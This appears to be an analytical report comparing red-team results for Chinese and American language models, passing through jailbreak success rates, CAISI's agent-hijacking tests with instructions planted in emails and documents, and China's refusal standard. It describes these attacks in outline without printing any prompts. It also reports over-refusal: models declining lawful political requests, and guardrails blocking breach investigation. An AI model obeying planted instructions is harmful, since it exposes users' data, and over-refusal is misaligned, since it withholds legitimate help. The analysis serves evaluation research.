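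The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models". Split among eight models and five strategies, that would be about 12 conversations per combination, too few to produce a rate such as Mistral's 94.78%. They probably meant at least 499 per model. With 499 each, the 95% interval around a model's rate would be at most about four percentage points either way if the conversations were independent, but many share the same aim, so it would be somewhat wider.

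### Whether country predicts rank

The table ranks all eight models by attack success rate, with 1 being the lowest. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the five multi-turn strategies.

| Model | Country | Single-prompt rank | Multi-turn rank | Range across strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 5 | 1 | 19.80% to 32.56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 1= | 2 | 36.40% to 43.26% |
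| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 3 | 3 | 46.34% to 50.32% |
| Phi-4 | US | 1= | 4 | 49.13% to 60.71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 7 | 5 | 71.48% to 86.91% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 4 | 6 | 81.75% to 89.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 6 | 7 | 81.82% to 91.33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 8 | 8 | 89.15% to 95.00% |

Under multi-turn attack, the models fall into two groups. With every strategy, Gemma, gpt-oss, GLM and Phi-4 failed at most 61% of the time, and the other four failed at least 71% of the time. Both groups include Chinese and American models. The order within each group is less certain, since GLM and Phi-4 swap places depending on the strategy, as do Qwen and Llama.

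Pairing each of the three Chinese models with each of the four American ones gives 12 comparisons. The Chinese model did worse in 8 of them, under both single-prompt and multi-turn attack. If country were unrelated to rank, the expected number would be 6.

An exact rank test shows how easily chance could produce that result. Leaving out Mistral and renumbering, the Chinese models hold multi-turn ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. There are 35 ways to assign three of the seven ranks to China, with an average sum of 12. In 22 of them, the sum is at least as far from 12 as 14 is, so

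$$p=\frac{22}{35}\approx 0.63$$

Country therefore predicts rank poorly in Cisco's data, but seven models are too few to rule out a real difference between the countries. Even if the three Chinese models had taken the bottom three places, the p-value would have been 2/35, or about 0.06. The models were also not a random sample of either country's output, so results for these seven may not apply to others.

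Chang and colleagues' own explanation is developers' priorities. In support, they suggest that Alibaba trains Qwen to be helpful across a wide range of requests, which attackers can exploit by giving a harmful request an innocent purpose. Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, had run safety benchmarks on GLM-4.5 and acknowledged "room for improvement" in some categories.

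This explanation fits the ranking better than nationality. According to Cisco, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. Comparing each of these three developers' models with each of the other five gives 15 pairs, and the model from the group of three did worse in 13 of them. Both exceptions involve Llama. The same rank test gives p ≈ 0.14, so this pattern could also be chance, particularly as the grouping comes from Cisco's own attempt to explain the results.

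Gemma's low multi-turn rate is harder to attribute to safety training, which should also have helped against prompts that manipulate context. Those prompts worked on Gemma 33.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Qwen and 5.1% for gpt-oss. Tests of larger Gemma models would help settle the question, and Cisco lists comparisons within model families as future work.

### The dispute over CAISI's framing

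President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST still lists assessments of "U.S. and adversary" systems among the centre's tasks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Axios reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used it to argue for broader export controls.

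Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, and so has an interest in the subject too. The essay's main objections are that CAISI:

- blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running its weights locally, which does not;
- left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and older American ones;
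- used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce;
- treated a shortage of money for safety training as a security threat.

Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights. NIST does not allege any in its key findings, though talk of adversary AI may well have led some readers to assume there were some. The login details that leaked in CAISI's simulations went to a simulated attacker who had hijacked the agent, not to DeepSeek.

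Running the weights locally does not prevent the agent hijacking that CAISI measured. Hartford invites readers to run DeepSeek on their own machine and watch it send no data, which is a fair test of a model without tools. But an agent with access to email can send data wherever a planted instruction directs it, regardless of whose computer the model runs on. CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights, not its app, so the hijacking results apply to the local use that Hartford recommends. Hartford does advise developers to add their own safeguards, including guard models.

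The objection about missing models is stronger, although CAISI did include one American open model. According to Hansen, in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, xAI's Grok was also absent. Grok-4 had done worse than R1 on Stanford's version of HarmBench. Adding such models could have changed the American average considerably. If four models fail 8% of the time on average, a fifth that fails 90% of the time raises the average to about 24%. DeepSeek would still have looked much worse, but the American models would have looked less uniform. Older models would have added useful context, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had also failed most of the time in Cisco's January 2025 test.

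Hartford also calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test results. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised that model's rate of unsafe answers by only 3.3 percentage points. Newer Chinese models had caught up on this measure by then. Jailbreaks did not raise the rate of unsafe answers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.6.

DeepSeek could probably have afforded more safety training, given how little computing its existing training had used. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University had already produced a retrained version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Even if a lack of money had limited the safety training, a company choosing a model would still need to know that DeepSeek's was easy to hijack.

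Private benchmarks limit what outsiders can check. CAISI has a good reason to keep some of its tests secret, because developers can train on public ones. Cisco's prompts are also private. But anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, test them with AgentDojo or a public set of harmful requests, and see whether the results broadly agree with CAISI's and Cisco's. The closed models are harder to check because their developers can change them or their filters at any time.

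In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) compared CAISI's capability scores for DeepSeek V3.1 with DeepSeek's own. The two sets agreed within the usual margin of error on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but CAISI's score was far lower on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI later acknowledged that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators' for models in general, not just Chinese ones, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text a model may produce. The comparison shows that CAISI did not mark DeepSeek down on every test, but it doesn't validate the jailbreak and hijacking results.

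CAISI's scores support Lutnick's word "dominates" for the best American model in some subjects, but not for American models as a group. GPT-5 was well ahead of V3.1 in hacking and competition maths, but only 0.8 points ahead in general knowledge. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 narrowly in graduate-level science and by 11 points in competition maths. NIST was more careful, writing that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

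CAISI's later work is further evidence that its mandate did not determine its results. In July 2026 it reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish that finding.

The mandate probably influenced what CAISI studied and how officials described it more than it influenced the measurements. The policy proposals need separate arguments. The hijacking results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek-based agents away from government email, at least without extra protection. They have little bearing on a ban on using DeepSeek for other purposes, and the jailbreak results have even less, because jailbreaking requires a user who wants the model to misbehave. Both sets of results are even less relevant to export controls, because FDD bases its case for them on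 DeepSeek's rapid progress and dependence on American chips, which better guardrails would not change.

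## What Chinese rules ask models to refuse

Most American tests of Chinese models use requests that American companies or agencies consider harmful. Chinese developers must also satisfy Chinese regulators, whose rules concentrate on politics, discrimination and public order. When researchers in China wrote a test that included those subjects, most of the Chinese models refused about twice as often as the American ones.

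### Rules for services, not for weights

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of July 2023 require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or internal use, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). Providers include anyone who offers a service through an API, according to the Library of Congress (2023). If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also apply for a security assessment and register its algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS.

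All these duties apply to companies that run a service. A company that only posts weights for download may not count as running one, and the rules don't cover a foreign company that serves the weights to foreign customers. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also run services in China, and it is probably simplest for them to train one set of weights for both their services and public download.

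The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out the tests in detail and lists 31 risks in five groups. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the many organisations that helped draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process.

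| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or finance |

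To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of sampled questions it should answer. In a broader test, at least 90% of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

The refusal questions need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups. Each risk needs at least 20 questions, so the questions for these risks account for at least 340 of the 500-question minimum. The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could include a request for malware under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require this, so a model could pass the refusal test without being asked about hacking.

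A model also cannot simply refuse everything political, because the questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The standard does not supply the questions, so whoever writes them has some freedom to decide which political questions a model should answer.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing. A developer can't meet it with a filter alone and has to train the behaviour into the weights, so downloaded copies of the model have it too. Public services also need system-level safeguards, including checks on user input.

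The standard sets a numerical target for refusing plain requests but not for resisting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, assessors instead check that the provider has a way to detect malicious inputs and keeps records. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition between developers.

The standard's section on models that run on a user's device comes closest to covering downloaded weights. It requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, screen answers with keyword lists, keep logs and send out security updates. These duties depend on the provider staying in contact with the device, which a developer can't do once a stranger has copied the weights.

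### Guidance on frontier and open models

Later guidance covers a wider range of dangers. TC260, the committee behind the standard, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. This version classifies risks more finely and sets out principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks.

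China's rules for frontier AI are much looser than the refusal test. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said the rules do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

The government has so far let developers publish their strongest weights. Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That may change. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Concordia AI described the export controls of October 2026 as "not the end of open weight". Such controls would restrict access to models without changing what the models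 refuse.

### ELBench

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI in education, provides the clearest evidence that Chinese developers don't simply train models to refuse less. It includes 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 sensitive-looking questions that it should answer, and 100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes.

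| Model | Country | Refused forbidden requests | Answered legitimate questions | Resisted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7 | 99.7 | 72.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0 | 98.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0 | 100 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7 | 100 | 43.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4 | 100 | 56.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
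| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 50.4 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 42.0 | 100 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 39.5 | 100 | 100 |

Four of the six Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of the forbidden requests, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for the American models. The other two, ByteDance's Doubao and the education model InnoSpark-235B, refused fewer, but still more than any American model. None of the nine models refused many legitimate questions.

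Models that refused more plain requests did not reliably resist more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 refused the fewest plain requests but resisted every jailbreak, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused nearly all the plain requests but resisted fewer than half the jailbreaks. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two rates is about −0.2, which is compatible with no relationship. The three models that resisted at least 90% of the jailbreaks are all closed, so filters may have helped them.

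Jiang and colleagues divided the forbidden requests into region-specific ones, which concern state governance, core values, ethnicity and religion, and universal-harm ones, which concern privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The gap between Chinese and American models was 28.9 percentage points larger on the region-specific requests (95% interval 18.8 to 38.5).

The averages give a rough idea of the gap on universal harms. The four general-purpose Chinese models refused 88% of all the forbidden requests on average and the American ones 44%, a gap of 44 points. If a share $w$ of the requests was region-specific, the gap on universal harms was about

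$$44-28.9\,w$$

which is roughly 30 points if the two kinds were equally common and at least 15 points whatever the mixture. Chinese models therefore seem to have refused more even when the request had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

The American models did not necessarily give dangerous help with the rest. In a separate set of harmful requests, where a good teacher would steer the student towards something safe, GPT-5.4 did so every time and Claude 98% of the time. Steering students this way could have lowered the models' scores on requests where the correct response was a refusal. The requests also came from a school setting, so the results show little about how the models handle expert questions on weapons or hacking.

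Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, found a similar contrast between plain and disguised requests in Chinese. They tested Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 with 538 risky prompts and 8,877 versions altered by tricks such as rearranging or encoding the text. Between 0.93% and 3.35% of answers to the plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of answers to the altered ones. The study included no American models.

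### The same petition in China and Canada

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them and the non-Chinese models 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS. The difference was smaller on less sensitive questions.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what triggers the refusals. It first compares four Chinese and four American models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests, but this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

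Their second experiment was more revealing because it compared each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
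| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

In one example, Kimi drew up a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. The American models were also more cautious about China, so Chinese regulation can't fully explain the difference.

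The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise people and 32.6% of requests merely to express an opinion. They refused requests to organise pro-government activity more often (53.7%) than requests to criticise a government without organising anyone (42%). Three of the four models correctly identified such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so an inability to tell the two apart does not explain those refusals.

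These refusals were easy to get around. An automated search, with up to 64 attempts per request, got the Chinese models to help with 74.5% of the English political requests they had at first refused. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 2% per attempt would produce that result. Liu and colleagues describe their jailbreak results as preliminary. As in ELBench, they found essentially no relationship between how often a model refused and how well its refusals held up.

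The experiment can't show how much of this behaviour is in the weights, because Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a host's content filter as refusals. One of the two small open-weight models is Chinese and the other is American.

### English and Chinese answers

CAISI scored models on the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points their answers agree with, not on how often they refuse questions about Chinese politics. Its DeepSeek evaluation used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

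CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Someone using the model in English would therefore see little of the slant that appears in Chinese. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for V3.1.

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, with a less straightforward result.

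| Result for the four Chinese models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals when a request concerned China, not a foreign country | 62 points | About 20 points |
| Extra refusals when a request involved organising people | 27.1 points | 29.2 points |
| Political answers that avoided the request without refusing | 2% | 23% |

In Chinese, the models more often gave heavily qualified answers or sent the user to official channels. A test that counts only explicit refusals would therefore make the models look more open in Chinese than they are. Counting these answers as refusals widens the China gap in Chinese, but the gap is still smaller than in English.

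Some of the slant may come from training data rather than from rules or safety training. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* paper in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media 3% to nearly 10% of the time. A model can pick up such material without anyone intending it to, and CAISI's score does not separate this effect from that of rules or safety training.

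### What China's own testers found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests Chinese models for risks that have little to do with politics. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models, apparently focused on coding: nine from Qwen, four from GLM and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT anonymised most of its detailed results, so customers can't easily use them to avoid the riskiest models.

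CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group also found sensitive content in 6% of the full-size R1's reasoning. In another test, attacks tripled an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output, though a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less serious than one from 20% to 60%.

CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in 2026, including ones for coding models, AI agents and smartphones. Chinese institutions are therefore aware of weaknesses that the national refusal test does not measure.

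### Crowded out, or trained for a different examiner?

One explanation for the weak results in American tests is that work on political content took time away from work on weapons and cyber misuse. The standard gives this some support, since it requires hundreds of questions about politics and discrimination but none specifically about hacking or biological weapons. A small safety team with a registration deadline would sensibly start with the required questions.

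But in ELBench, Chinese models refused more on universal harms too, when they should have refused less on everything other than politics if political training had used up the available effort. Money was probably not the constraint either, given how cheap R1's harmlessness training was. The pattern in later models also doesn't fit well. In CAISI's 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, so political training would have had to displace biology training while leaving much of the cyber training intact.

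The other explanation, that each side trained for its own regulators and customers, accounts for more of the evidence. HarmBench reflects American companies' policies, whereas ELBench includes Chinese political norms, where Chinese models have their largest lead. This explanation also fits Chinese models' weak resistance to jailbreaks, because China's standard sets a 95% target for refusing plain requests but no target for refusing jailbreak attempts.

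The two explanations can both be partly true, since a regulator's priorities affect how a safety team spends its time. To separate them, researchers would need to know how much of each developer's safety training covers politics, weapons and hacking, and how that changed after the standard took effect, but developers disclose little of this. Either way, a high refusal rate on a Chinese test is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker or refuse a dangerous question about biology.

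## Tests of DeepSeek V4, Kimi and GLM in 2026

China's national standard sets a target for refusing plain requests but none for resisting jailbreaks, and the 2026 test results are consistent with that. The newest Chinese models refused most or all openly harmful requests. Under jailbreaks, their failure rates ranged from near zero to near 100 percent, depending on the model and the attack. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also wrote exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when testers asked without stating a malicious purpose.

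### Where Llama 4 did worse than Chinese models

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Many of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The only American open-weight models it tested were Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

In several tests, the team sent each harmful request unchanged, then sent it again wrapped in well-known jailbreaks from a public collection. GPT-4o graded most of the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful outcomes, and the last column shows how many of the seven Chinese open-weight models did better than Llama 4.

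| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-4.7 | Did better than Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, plain requests | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4 of 7 |
| Harmful content, jailbreaks | 30.5 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 6 of 7 |
| Environmental harm, jailbreaks | 20.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 6 of 7 |
| Harm in specific industries, jailbreaks | 26.4 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6 of 7 |
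| Catastrophic risks | 42.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 2 of 7 |

Llama 4's poor results came mainly from jailbreaks. On plain requests for harmful content, it was within two percentage points of all the Chinese models in the table.

The jailbreak gap is too large to be due to chance. Llama 4 gave a harmful answer in about 457 of 1,500 jailbreak attempts, and Kimi K2.5 in 11. The total of 1,500 is inferred from the rates for plain requests, which move in steps of 2%. That implies 50 requests in each of the six content categories, or 300 requests, each tried with five jailbreaks.

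Llama 4's age does not fully explain its higher failure rate. It came out before most of these Chinese models, whose developers had more time to train against well-known jailbreaks. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 are both older than Llama 4, and they failed only 4.7% and 4.3% of the time on harmful content.

Llama 4 was easier to jailbreak on everyday harms, but in the test of catastrophic risks it gave less help with mass-casualty weapons than most of its Chinese rivals. Most of that test measures whether a model would seek power, copy itself or escape human control, which has little to do with refusing users. One part covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Llama 4 failed 60.0% of that part, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.4%). Kimi K2.5 failed 55.0%, and the other six Chinese open models failed between 69.4% and 94.4%.

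DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, was the only Chinese open model that did worse than Llama 4 in all three jailbreak tests. It failed on 45.3% of the jailbreaks for harmful content, compared with 9.6% for the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that improving a model's reasoning can make it less safe. DeepSeek may instead have given Speciale less safety training, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

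### Fifteen minutes' work against DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American models, but the evaluation covered only capability and cost. Ten days later, the non-profit FAR.AI published a test of V4 Pro's guardrails.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, asked V4 Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every plain request. They then tried three attacks, none of which required expertise in machine learning.

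| Attacker's time | ASR |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | 100% |
| About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak someone had already shared on social media for the previous model, V3.2. It worked on V4 Pro without changes, so DeepSeek had either not tried to fix this weakness or had tried and failed.

Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, which limits the danger, but DeepSeek V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

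FAR.AI did not give the number of prompts, but the 99.6% figure offers a clue. With $n$ prompts, the highest rate below 100% is $1-1/n$. If 99.6% is a simple share of all prompts, then after rounding

$$\frac{1}{n}\le 0.0045 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge 223$$

so the sample was probably several times larger than Cisco's 50 requests to R1. With one failure in 223, the 95% interval for the ASR would start at about 97.5%.

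The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so the attacks also got past any filters DeepSeek was running there. A downloaded copy without filters is unlikely to resist the attacks better.

Other tests of V4 Pro produced far lower figures. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks did not raise its rate of unsafe answers. In a study that Ubicloud commissioned, 6.5% of standard jailbreaks worked, and in the education benchmark ELBench, 57% did. Much of this spread probably reflects the choice of attacks, as with the differing results for R1-0528 in 2025. If a benchmark uses ten jailbreaks, one of which always works on a model and nine of which never do, it will report an average attack success rate of 10%, but an attacker who knows the one that works will succeed every time.

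FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro included no other model, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's guardrails were weaker than those of an American open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in two American models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies that host those models can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, but DeepSeek can do so only on its own service.

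### CAISI's four tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or agent security.

| Test | What CAISI used | Result for GLM-5.2 |
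|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, plain and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, plain and with public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
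| Agent hijacking | The best of 31 public attacks, then new attacks tailored to each model | No public attack worked; tailored attacks took longer to work than on other open models |

The American models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all ran with their hosts' filters on. The Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, ran without added filters, so the fairest comparison is among these three.

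The 30 cyber requests covered planning attacks, developing exploits, committing sabotage and evading defences. Much of this work has legitimate uses, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, which made refusal the right answer.

CAISI measured how often each model fully complied. It also checked the answers for keywords relevant to each request to measure how much useful detail they contained, because a model can comply with a jailbreak and still give no useful information. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

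With only 30 requests in the sample, each one moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points. A model that complied with three would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

**Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The American models' filters may explain some of that gap. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 answered even more often than GLM-5.2. None of the three Chinese models had filters, so this suggests that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to be somewhat more cautious than the other two.

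The test did not measure whether answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against a model as much as a useful one. CAISI describes the questions as sensitive, not malicious. Some of the American models' refusals may have been over-refusals, which the assessment did not test for.

To test hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and planted instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. The attacker had four different aims, making 12 combinations of aim and hiding place. For each combination, CAISI chose the public attack that worked best in one set of scenarios and measured its success in another, so that an attack that did best by luck in the first set would not inflate the results.

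None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model, all with the same goal and the same place to hide the instructions. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, so it can still be hijacked. Even so, it is a marked improvement on the Chinese models of 2025, when CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow planted instructions.

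### Why GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests but wrote exploits

The exploit-development tasks came from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. It gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Security researchers do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is, and nothing in the task suggests that the user is a criminal.

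GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the 10 tasks. That is still compatible with a true refusal rate $q$ of up to about 31%, from

$$(1-q)^{10}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.31$$

but a model that refuses less than a third of such tasks offers little protection.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive tasks when the request isn't framed as malicious. This is most likely because Z.ai trained the model to react to a stated malicious purpose and not to the technical work itself. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose, while all 30 cyber requests did, and wrapping those requests in a jailbreak did not necessarily hide it.

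Adding a public jailbreak to a request may make a model less likely to give a harmful answer, because developers can train on known jailbreaks. In the science tests by Tong and colleagues, nine of the 13 models gave harmful answers less often when the request came with a jailbreak. The rate fell from 24.8% to 1.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 26.7% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.5, but rose from 25.6% to 52.6% for Llama 3.3. Without jailbreaks, the rate was between 23% and 30% for every model, which suggests that some of the "harmful" requests were ordinary science questions that all the models would answer.

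CAISI did not test this explanation. Evaluators could test it directly by giving the model the same exploit task with and without a stated criminal purpose and comparing the refusals.

If the explanation is right, GLM-5.2's good jailbreak result is little evidence of how hard the model is to misuse for hacking, because attackers don't need a jailbreak when the model doesn't refuse their requests.

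American weights seem to have a similar gap. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals, but with their trained refusals still active. Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The refusals trained into GPT-5.5 and Claude did not stop them from writing exploits. If the public versions do refuse such work, the filters around them are probably much of the reason.

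SaferAI, another safety non-profit, reached a similar result. According to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, but those requests were openly criminal. SaferAI was also measuring what the models could do, and its tasks were probably worded more like ExploitBench's. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude may again reflect filters as well as training.

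Refusals like Claude's can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on leading American models declined to help. This is one incident, but it shows that attackers and defenders can need the same work done. A filter that blocks all exploit development therefore stops both. A model that refuses only when users state bad intentions will help defenders, but also attackers who don't reveal their aims.

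### Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together and published their first results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes did not report how often it refused plain harmful requests or how well it resisted jailbreaks, so their finding resembles CAISI's on GLM-5.2's exploit tasks and does not show whether K3 would have refused an openly criminal request.

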